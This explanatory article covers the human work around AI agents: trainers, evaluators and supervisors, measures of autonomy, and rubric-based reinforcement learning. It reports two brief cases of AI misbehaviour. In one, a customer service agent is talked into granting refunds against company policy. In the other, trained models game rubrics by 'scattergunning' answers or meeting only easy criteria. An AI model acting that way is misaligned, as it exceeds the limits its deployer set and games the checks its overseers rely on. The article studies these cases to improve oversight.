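# The people behind AI agents: trainers, evaluators, supervisors and the hidden labour in "autonomous" systems

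## AI agents and the people who work around them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to look up records, run code, fill in forms or send messages. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text by processing a huge amount of it. Companies sell agents for customer service, programming, research and office work, and often call them autonomous, though the word has more than one meaning. People still write the agents' instructions, check their output, approve the riskier actions and help when an agent gets stuck. Sometimes people do the job themselves, and customers do not always know.

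### What makes a system an agent

The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged this in a February 2026 study and used a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defines an agent much more broadly, as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

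An agent differs from a chatbot because it can use tools. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), most people could only use AI models as question-and-answer machines until a couple of years ago. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for software developers, counts a system as an agent if it takes action through other systems, but not if it only answers questions. For example, a shop's chatbot can tell a customer how long the return period lasts, while an agent can find the order, check that the return period hasn't ended, and refund the customer.

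OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds the stricter condition that the language model must control the sequence of steps. The model must choose the next tool, recognise when the task is complete, and stop and return control if something fails. A program that follows a fixed script and uses a language model only to sort angry emails from polite ones would not qualify.

An agent's run has four parts: a goal, a plan, a series of tool calls and a result. The user supplies the goal, and the model works out at least part of the plan. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a biology laboratory, point out that the user thereby hands over both the action and the discretion over how to carry it out. The amount of discretion varies a lot. A coding agent may get one sentence and a folder of files, whereas a refund agent usually gets a procedure.

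To set up tool calls, a developer lists the functions that the model may use and the information each one needs. During a conversation, the model produces a request, for example to look up an order number. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces either another request or a reply. The loop runs until the model replies without calling a tool, or until an error or a limit on the number of turns ends it. The separation between request and execution matters for the people around the agent because a developer can place a person between the two, for example after the model has requested a refund but before any money moves.

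### A refund agent, from setup to repair

The software company Intercom sells a customer service agent named Fin, and its help pages describe in some detail how an online shop would set Fin up to handle refund requests.

Some of the human work is done before the shop signs up. The developer trained the model partly on material that people wrote, labelled or corrected, and contractors supply many of those people. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) studied workers in France who did this kind of task for earlier AI systems. The workers read sentences aloud for voice assistants or circled tomatoes in photographs of salads, sometimes without knowing what the client would use the work for.

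The shop's own staff then teach the agent this job. Torrez, in *[Fin Guidance] Refund and Return Conversations*, sets out one retailer's rules. Fin first asks for the order number, photographs of the item and the reason for the return, plus a video of the unboxing if the customer reports damage. It offers store credit, then an exchange, then a warranty repair for a defect, and mentions a refund only as the last option. It passes a request to a human if the sum exceeds a set limit, if the customer threatens legal action, or if the same customer has already made several returns. These are the nontechnical instructions a manager would give a new employee, and OpenAI recommends starting from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents. Another language model can turn a help article into numbered instructions, but a person still has to choose the article and notice if its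 policy is out of date.

Someone also has to connect Fin to the order and payment systems, which takes time. In *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, Perrott describes a stopgap in which a staff member performs the unfinished refund step by hand whenever the agent reaches it, so that the shop can test the rest of the procedure. Staff also test the agent by playing the customer in a preview window or by running simulated conversations and judging the answers.

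Once the agent is live, it may handle an ordinary refund without staff. In an example on Fin's product page, the agent checks the order history, compares the date with the return window, calculates a partial credit and pays it, "all without a human agent". But the shop can make Fin stop and wait for a decision, and Perrott's first example of when to do this is refund approval. A card then appears in the staff inbox, or in the messaging program Slack, with a question and any data the agent has fetched, such as the customer's spending or risk score. An employee can enter a decision, typically yes or no with a reason, and Fin resumes where it paused. Or the employee can take over the conversation, and Fin stops. If nobody answers before a deadline, Fin tells the customer and passes the conversation to the staff. If somebody answers in time, the customer sees no interruption, unless the shop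 has told Fin to mention that it is checking with a colleague.

A shop can add another check on the payment side. *Set up two-party approvals*, from the large payment processor Stripe, describes a rule that holds a new refund until a designated reviewer accepts it. Escalation, the handing over of a case from an agent to a person, can also happen for reasons other than money. OpenAI advises limiting failed attempts, so that an agent hands over the case if it still cannot work out what the customer wants after several tries.

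People also have to repair agents when they make mistakes. Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, reports an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer service agent that approved refunds against company policy. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes what looks like the same case and attributes the problem to a customer who talked the agent into a refund and then posted a glowing review, after which the agent granted refunds more and more freely. That explanation deserves some caution, because both executives work for companies that sell help with controlling such systems, and a language model does not ordinarily learn from one conversation to the next unless somebody has given it a memory or retrains it. Whatever the cause, somebody has to notice that refunds are climbing, read the conversations, decide which payments were wrong,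 rewrite an instruction or add an approval step, and test the agent again.

### Five kinds of human work

The people in this example do five different things. In the table, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use (here, the shop), and the developer is the one that built the model or the product.

| Kind of work | In the refund example | When | Who usually employs the person |
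| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching: giving the agent examples, instructions, corrections or grading criteria | Writes the rules on store credit and returns | Before the agent works, and again after a fault | The model developer or its contractor for general skills; the deployer for the particular job |
| Evaluating: judging whether finished work, or the steps behind it, is correct | Reads completed refund conversations and marks the errors | After the work, including after test runs | The model developer or its contractor during training; the deployer once the agent is in use |
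| Supervising: approving, watching, redirecting or stopping the agent | Approves or refuses a large refund | During the work | The deployer, or nobody, if the user does it |
| Assisting: helping with a situation that the agent cannot settle alone | Tells the agent whether a photograph shows real damage | During the work, when the agent is stuck | The deployer, the company that runs the product, or a contractor |
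| Substituting: doing the task that the product is said to do | Pays the refund by hand | During the work, in the agent's place | The deployer, the company that sells the product, or a contractor |

Supervising and assisting an agent can look identical on the screen, and the same employee might do both within five minutes. If the card reads "May I refund $400?", the employee is supervising, because they permit or forbid an action the agent has proposed. When the question is whether a photograph shows a crack or a smudge, the employee is assisting by supplying an answer the agent doesn't have.

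Evaluating and supervising differ in timing. Tubaro and colleagues used three categories, preparation, verification and impersonation, which correspond roughly to teaching, evaluating and substituting, and they concede that the three overlap. Under verification they placed the operators at Julie Desk, a French company with an email assistant for scheduling meetings, who approved every reply before it was sent. For a system that acts on the world, it seems better to count those operators as supervisors, because they could stop a reply from going out. Someone who reads a wrong reply the next day can only record the error and perhaps get the instructions changed.

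Passi and Singh sort oversight only by time, into steering before the run, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. These categories fit the table reasonably well, except that steering includes setting an agent's permissions and budget as well as teaching. Setting those limits is closer to a supervisor's job, done in advance.

A person can substitute for an agent without deceiving anyone. When the employee takes over Fin's conversation and pays the refund, everyone at the shop can see it. But product statistics are a poor guide to how often this happens. In Perrott's list of outcomes, Fin records a conversation that an employee has taken over as an "assumed resolution", and uses "handoff" only when no employee answered in time.

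Many AI agents rely on their own users to supervise them. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, distinguish users from oversight personnel. For example, a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot while someone else monitors the exchange for signs of danger. The monitor may be a subject expert, such as a doctor, or someone trained only to spot system failures. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents commonly ask their own users for approval, so one person has to get a job done and also oversee the system doing it. When a coding agent fails, for instance, it returns control to the programmer using it, who has no support desk to turn to.

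### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for nearly all of this work, but it is too broad. Mitchell and colleagues define it as an approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase's looseness to three origins. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who has to prevent harm; in weapons control, a person who authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, a person whose responses become training data. Someone who promises "a human in the loop" may mean any of the three, and the third gives a customer no protection while the agent is working.

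A narrower usage is more helpful. A human is in the loop when the system cannot complete a step without that person's input or approval. A human is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can step in. Fin's approval step puts an employee in the loop, because a missed deadline sends the refund request to the staff instead of approving it. If the same shop let Fin pay refunds under $50 unaided while an employee followed the conversations on a dashboard and could intervene, that employee would be on the loop. One agent can work under both arrangements, depending on the sum.

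The second phrase also appears in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) uses "human-on-the-loop weapon" for a system that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can intervene and end the engagement. The US military's directive on the subject calls this a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". In its earlier report on such weapons, Human Rights Watch also counted as fully autonomous any weapon whose human supervision is so limited that the operator is on the loop only in name. Supervision of refunds can be nominal in the same way, since an employee with four hundred open conversations on the dashboard has the power to step in but may never use it.

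### Job titles

These people have no settled job title. Srinivasan and Wei (2026), in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, propose "agent manager" for the leader responsible for how agents learn, perform and work safely alongside staff. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, a trade-press account of the idea, lists duties that combine teaching, evaluating and supervising: setting performance metrics, monitoring outputs, auditing decisions and overseeing retraining.

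Customer service has its own job titles for this work. Intercom's *2026 customer service planning series* recommends four roles: an AI operations lead who owns daily performance, a knowledge manager who maintains the help content the agent draws on, a conversation designer who decides how it talks and when it hands over, and a support automation specialist who builds the actions it can take. The last three mostly teach the agent, while the operations lead combines teaching with oversight, giving the agent what Intercom calls "constant supervision, evaluation, and tuning". Other titles include "Fin Ops" specialist at the marketing software company Dotdigital and Digital Support Engineer at The Access Group. Intercom sells the agent that many of these people look after, so its account is partly a sales pitch, but the company acknowledges that most teams begin by spreading the duties among existing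 staff.

Job titles can also mislead. Julie Desk's founders predicted new jobs for "AI Trainers" and "AI Supervisors", and gave as their example the operators who corrected the machine's mistakes and approved its emails. What a person does, and at what point in the agent's work, is a safer guide than their title. Many of these people have no special title. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue in *Your AI agent can be a teammate* that any employee who uses an agent becomes responsible for directing and overseeing it, and that most companies have not trained their employees to do so.

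## What it means to call a system autonomous, and how to measure it

A vendor who calls a refund agent autonomous could mean that the agent can settle a refund without help (capability), that the shop lets it do so (permission), or that refunds now take up very little of anyone's working time (labour). A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a buyer has to know which one a number measures.

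Researchers also define autonomy in different ways. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats it as a capability boundary, meaning how complex a task an agent can reliably complete without human help. In an essay on autonomy levels for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Under their definition, the developer chooses the level of autonomy, because the same model with the same tools can be set up to ask the user before every step or never to ask. Neither definition includes the hours of work that people put in.

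Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's permission to act from its capability. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which is allowed to run in the background all day without supervision, while a much more capable agent with many more tools keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

An agent's permissions also don't determine how much human labour it uses. Suppose a shop's agent prepares every refund correctly but has almost no permission to act, so an employee must click a button to pay each one. At five seconds a click, 500 refunds take about 42 minutes of work. Another shop gives its agent far more permission and lets it pay the same 500 refunds without approval, but an employee then spends two hours, nearly three times as long, reading the conversations and reversing wrong payments.

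### Scales of autonomy levels

Engineers have graded automation by levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and gives the SAE levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that regulators and industry can build on. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the user. Applied to refunds, they look like this:

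| Level | User's role | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Handles the refund and asks the agent for pieces of it, such as a summary of the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the steps with the agent and can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and asks for changes while the agent does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off a payment, supplies a missing password or clears some other obstacle |
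| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, presents several. In one, by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant at level 2 and contributes when a person calls on it, whereas in the table above the user is the consultant. A buyer told that an agent works "at consultant level" would have to ask whether the consultant is the AI or the user. Another scale in the compendium runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight. It combines range of skill and absence of supervision in one measure, though the two don't always increase together.

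Feng and colleagues' levels also describe only the role of the user, whom they define as whoever issues the request. An agent that needs nothing from its user is at level 5 even if the vendor employs many people to step in when it fails. This is the scale's biggest gap for anyone trying to count the people involved.

Autonomy levels are also coarse, so *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on chemistry agents, proposes reporting them alongside the number of mandatory human checkpoints divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. This ratio can differ widely between two agents at the same level. But it counts only planned checkpoints, so it leaves out a chemist who steps in to stop a bad experiment. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) combines the share of tasks that an agent generates for itself with how little it depends on outside decisions once it has a task.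 An agent could raise the resulting score by splitting its work into more tasks of its own.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives more help in each new round, starting with approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The agent's level is based on the least user involvement it needed to pass. This is a sensible way to measure how much help an agent needs, but it blurs the essay's distinction between an agent's ability and its design. An agent can fail the first round because it lacks the skill or because its developer built it to wait for a user's approval, and its level doesn't show which.

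### Steps and running time

The simplest way to measure an agent at work is to count the steps it takes before a person intervenes. The number tends to be small. In a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before someone intervened. But a step can be anything from opening a file to deleting a database, and the count depends heavily on the person using the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code, found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average. The figure was about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and twelve when they seemed to be an expert.

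A more basic flaw in measuring autonomy by uninterrupted running time is that a slow agent scores higher than a fast one. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, and tests, builds and idle gaps took up much of the rest. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

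Running time also depends on the product. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two products from the AI search company Perplexity, using sessions that began with nearly identical requests. The company's agent, Computer, worked for 26 minutes per session, and its search tool for 33 seconds. Because the opening requests were so similar, differences in their difficulty can't explain most of the gap.

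A long run may mean only that nobody checked the agent's work. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) argues that when programmers leave agents alone for hours or days, the code is often broken without their knowing it. Gorman relies on mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. This is an opinion based on cases Gorman has examined, but running time can't be used to refute it, because it doesn't measure whether the code works.

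### Counting interventions

An intervention rate is closer to what a buyer wants, though it depends on the denominator. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported an OpenAI finding that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The two figures do not establish a trend, because the tasks differ in length and the September figure leaves out failures.

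*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a better format, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* interventions each. Setting *k* to zero shows what the agent does alone, and removing the limit shows what it does with all the help it asks for. The values in between can show differences that neither end does. Suppose two agents each finish 40 of 100 tasks alone and 80 with unlimited help. If the first finishes 75 with at most one intervention per task and the second only 45, the second will need far more attention.

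Even then, interventions are not equal units, so two logs with ten interventions each may have little in common. In *From Tasks to Turns*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) restored saved sessions to the points before and after a human instruction, and let an agent finish the task alone from each. They made 506 such comparisons with sessions from real users. In 409 of them the final quality was identical, but the agent sometimes needed more computation to finish from the later point and sometimes less. In a separate set of code-repair tasks with simulated users, the remaining computation fell by more than 20% in 62.6% of the equal-quality comparisons and rose by more than 20% in 19.6%. The method can't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the agent was also working between the two points, and it doesn't measure human time.

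Some interventions happen only once. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, divides human intervention into one-time capability building and oversight that recurs with every run. If a scientist stops the agent from terminating other users' computing jobs on a shared machine and writes the rule down, nobody should have to step in for that again. *MatHarness* therefore treats only the recurring part as the measure of autonomy. That is reasonable for a laboratory that repeats one kind of study, but a shop that changes its returns policy every season would have to redo the "one-time" work with each change.

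### Automatic approval and agents per person

The share of actions that proceed without a user clicking to approve them measures permission directly. It is a weaker measure of attention, because people who click may not be reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

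Shares of automatic approval from before and after 14 August 2026 are not comparable. Since that date, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default sent each action to an automated classifier, which blocks the ones it rates as risky. Automatic approval now often means that software checked the action, whereas before it mostly meant that the user had waived the check.

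The ratio of agents to people makes the new way of working look most dramatic. Robotaxi companies use a similar ratio, vehicles per remote assistant. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile used about 71 agent-hours in a day. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

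These figures measure usage and don't show how much supervision each agent got or whether anyone kept its output. A researcher who starts ten agents and discards nine of the results still has a very high ratio. OpenAI also sets no limit on its employees' use. Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time, which would include much of the waiting that Blahunka found.

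### Human minutes

A more direct approach is to measure how much time people spend on the work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, did this for seven of its technical staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR regards these as soft upper bounds and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Running several agents at once may also have raised the higher figures.

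An agent's speed is a poor substitute for this kind of timing. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents delivered work 88% to 97% faster than people. Yet workers who used AI to automate their tasks became 17.7% slower, largely because of checking and debugging, while those who fitted AI into their existing routine became 24.3% more efficient. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025 and the slowdown may have disappeared, but the time an agent takes and the time a worker takes are still separate measurements.

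The human minutes spent on a finished task don't measure the quality of the work, unless "finished" means that the work passed some check. They are also easy to undercount. For example, a log of one programmer's session leaves out the time a colleague spends reviewing the code the next day.

### The AI Autonomy Coefficient

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a single number for exposing products in which people secretly do the work, a condition they call "Human-Instead-of-AI". The formula is:

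α = decisions made by the AI alone ÷ total decisions

A decision still counts as the AI's if a person checks it only afterwards or periodically. According to the paper, a healthy system should have an α between 0.8 and 1, and any product sold as AI with an α below 0.5 is a case of Human-Instead-of-AI. The paper's evidence is a single unnamed product, which scored 0.38 and spent over 90% of its decision-making resources on human time. A successor scored 0.45 at first and 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering.

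The coefficient α does not distinguish between people helping an AI and people doing its work for it. Suppose a shop's agent prepares 1,000 refunds correctly and an employee spends half a minute approving each one. The AI makes no decision alone, so α is 0, the worst possible score, even though the employee is only supervising. At a second shop, the agent settles 850 refunds and hidden staff do the other 150 from scratch. There α is a high 0.85, even though the staff are substituting for the agent.

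The paper's own cost equation adds the time people spend on their share of the cases to the time they spend reviewing a sample of the AI's. By this measure, the first shop uses 500 minutes of labour. If a refund takes ten minutes by hand, and staff at the second shop review one in ten of the agent's decisions at two minutes each, the second shop uses 1,670 minutes, more than three times as much, even though its system has the better score.

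The 0.38 and the 0.85 measure different things. The 0.38 is the share of decisions that the old product made alone. The 0.85 comes from a trial in which the AI and a person judged the same cases separately and every disagreement counted as a case that needed a human, so it measures capability, or at least agreement with people. The two numbers would be more informative together than either is alone. If an agent nearly always agrees with its reviewers but decides little alone, the people around it are supervising, whereas low scores on both suggest that people are doing the agent's job. Mairittha and colleagues also looked at what people did, which α leaves out, and found direct evidence of substitution in the old product, where over 90% of human effort went into redoing the AI's work or filtering its errors.

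### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applies several of these measures to real use. It draws on two sources of data. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine each call only in isolation. The second is Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, but only in one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

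Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

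People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching for trouble (on the loop). That is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks. These users are also unusual, because the approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

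Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A good part of the human work in these sessions was therefore helping Claude, which a count of approvals would leave out.

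In the API data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, which may explain the difference. The figure closest to a measure of labour is the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But these are employees of the developer, and the count doesn't measure how long each intervention took.

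The study covers one provider over a few months. Claude itself did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. In validation, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement, 87% and 67%, as upper bounds. The true share could still be higher, because Anthropic sees only what the record of a call contains and would miss a customer's employee reviewing the agent's work later in another program.

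Anthropic extended the work in June, when its study of expertise examined who makes the decisions in a session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic excluded non-interactive runs, which it describes as a substantial share of activity and in which people presumably do the least.

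### How many people will I still need?

For a shop considering a refund agent, human minutes per finished task comes closest to measuring how autonomous the agent is, provided the count includes everyone involved. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month. The agent passes 2,000 of them to staff, who spend eight minutes on each. Staff also spend two minutes checking each of 400 others, and 60 hours on instructions and tests. The total is 340 hours, or about two minutes per conversation. If each employee can give 120 hours a month to this work, the shop needs three people. Without the agent, it would need about eleven, at eight minutes per conversation.

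The vendor would probably advertise that the agent handles 80% of conversations by itself. That is true in this example, but the shop couldn't work out how many staff it needs without also knowing how long the other 20% take. Those may well take longer than the old average, since the agent now handles the easy cases.

Counting minutes of work also leaves out time spent waiting. If the shop wants a person to answer the agent's questions within five minutes at any hour, somebody has to be on duty all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours each, that takes more than four employees, even in a week when the agent asks no questions.

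## Agent trainers: people who teach agents a job

Some agent trainers work for model developers or their contractors. Training a model on the material they produce adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Others work for the deployer. They write instructions, maintain the documents the agent consults and correct its mistakes, usually without changing the weights. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of deployed agents used existing models without retraining them for the job.

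An agent that reviews contracts needs two kinds of teaching. A developer can teach it to read a liability clause, but only a company's own lawyers know how much liability the company will accept. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a test with 50 commercial contracts, each paired with one of four company policies, such as "risk-averse" or "vendor-standard". The policy determines which clauses count as violations.

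### From a contract to a practice task

Developers teach models partly through demonstrations, records of a task done well that the model learns to imitate. They also use practice, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes a small model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and then on 1,000 different practice tasks. The demonstrations were meant to teach it to inspect files and use tools, and the practice was meant to teach it to recover from errors and meet more of each task's requirements.

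A program can check whether code runs, but it can't judge the quality of a contract review, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader can mark one at a time. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training-data company Mercor had 256 experts build 480 banking, consulting and law tasks with rubrics, including 30 contract reviews. Mercor built these tasks to test agents, but it also sells ready-made tasks for training them.

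The experts first built simulated workplaces. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days playing partners, associates and customers on an invented project, writing the emails, spreadsheets and drafts that a real project would produce. The law workplaces contained an average of 161 files each. An agent can search the mail, open documents and run code there, as an employee would.

Suppose a lawyer writes a contract review task for such a workplace. The agent must compare a supplier's draft with the buyer's purchasing policy and list every clause that conflicts with it. Five clauses do. A sixth, on late delivery, also breaks the policy, but the files include an email in which the head of purchasing approved that exception. An agent that doesn't find the email will wrongly list the sixth clause as a conflict.

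Inventing problems for the agent to find has limits. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), on a model for Japanese law, reports that skill at spotting planted problems did not carry over to checklists based on the official commentary to model contracts. The commentary emphasised how a clause would later affect a startup, for example in a merger or a stock-market listing. A lawyer who has negotiated such deals is more likely to think of these consequences than someone who inserts errors into a template.

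The lawyer then writes the rubric. For this task it could have five required criteria, one per conflict, such as "states that the liability cap is below the policy's minimum of $2 million". A bonus criterion could add points for replacement wording, and a penalty criterion could deduct points for the false alarm on late delivery. Real rubrics can be much longer. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) shows one with 22 criteria for a question about who owns a musician's recordings. One criterion requires the answer to conclude that the albums are not "works made for hire", even though the contract calls them that.

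The rubric needs testing too, because a model grader (a language model that scores another model's output) will apply it thousands of times. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Surge AI, another training-data company. The rubric's writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the model grader agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader flagged the words "his heart", so the writer had to spell out what counted as alliteration. A second expert then reviews the work. At Mercor, experts who hadn't seen the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, which revealed minor problems in 10%.

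### From a score to a training signal

The simplest way to compute a score is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weights of those the answer meets. Mehta and colleagues use a variant with separate terms for bonuses and penalties:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

The developer chooses α and β. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.5, four attempts at the contract review might score as follows:

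| Attempt | Conflicts found | Replacement wording | False alarm | Reward | Difference from average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 of 5 | No | No | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| B | 5 of 5 | Yes | No | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| C | 5 of 5 | No | Yes | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | 4 of 5 | No | Yes | 0.3 | −0.4 |

GRPO, a common method, uses each attempt's difference from the group's average score as the training signal, usually after dividing it by the spread of the scores. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model's choices in attempts A and B become slightly more likely and those in C and D slightly less likely. It repeats this over many tasks. Mehta and colleagues report 16 attempts per task for one set of agent tasks.

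The ranking depends on the size of the penalty, β. Attempt A missed a real conflict and still beat attempt C, which found all five but raised a false alarm. If β were 0.1, C would score 0.9 and beat A. The choice of β therefore determines whether missing a problem counts as worse than inventing one, a question a senior lawyer would have views on. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, leaves more of this to the lawyers, who give each criterion between −10 and 10 points.

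If all four attempts had scored the same, they would have provided no signal. A task is therefore useful only if the model's scores on it vary, and experts try out their tasks on current models while writing them. Tasks also become less useful as models improve. In January 2026 the best agent met 39.5% of the criteria in an average APEX-Agents task. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a best score of 84.2%, although Mercor has since changed both the tasks and the grader.

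### Does expert teaching work?

Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 expert-written tasks, and the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A much larger model practised in a simulated company, where its success rate on unseen tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its score also rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate customer-service test. These are substantial gains from little data. But Surge AI sells this kind of data, and the small model's result comes from a single training run.

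A rubric can still miss what makes work good. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. When the lawyers chose the better of two answers, their ranking nearly matched the intended order (an average correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect). When they scored the answers with rubrics, the correlation was only 0.150, and the work took more than twice as long. This casts serious doubt on the assumption that a detailed rubric captures expert judgement, although the result may not hold for differences between real lawyers' work, because the researchers created the three levels by prompting one model in different ways. Bankers consulted for *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly complained that existing tests, including APEX-Agents, had incomplete rubrics and tasks that were too simple.

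Models also learn to satisfy the easier criteria. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), training improved style, phrasing and format the most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. Mercor (2026) found agents "scattergunning", or giving several answers where a professional would commit to one. This was sometimes a fair response to missing information, but it could also earn points. Mercor therefore had experts audit the tasks and added a grader that gives such answers no credit.

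Developers are also automating part of the trainers' work. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), AI agents built thousands of practice environments, wrote the tasks and refined the rubrics. The reason, according to *WorkGenesis* (2026), is that building workplaces one at a time takes sustained and costly professional effort. Rubrics written by models have been less accurate so far. Mehta and colleagues cite a gap of about 27 percentage points between them and rubrics written by people. That gap may well be closing, since the models are improving.

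### The market for expert trainers

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and were discussing twice that by July. Handshake, a recruiting company that moved into training data, said in April that its revenue was running at over $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January.

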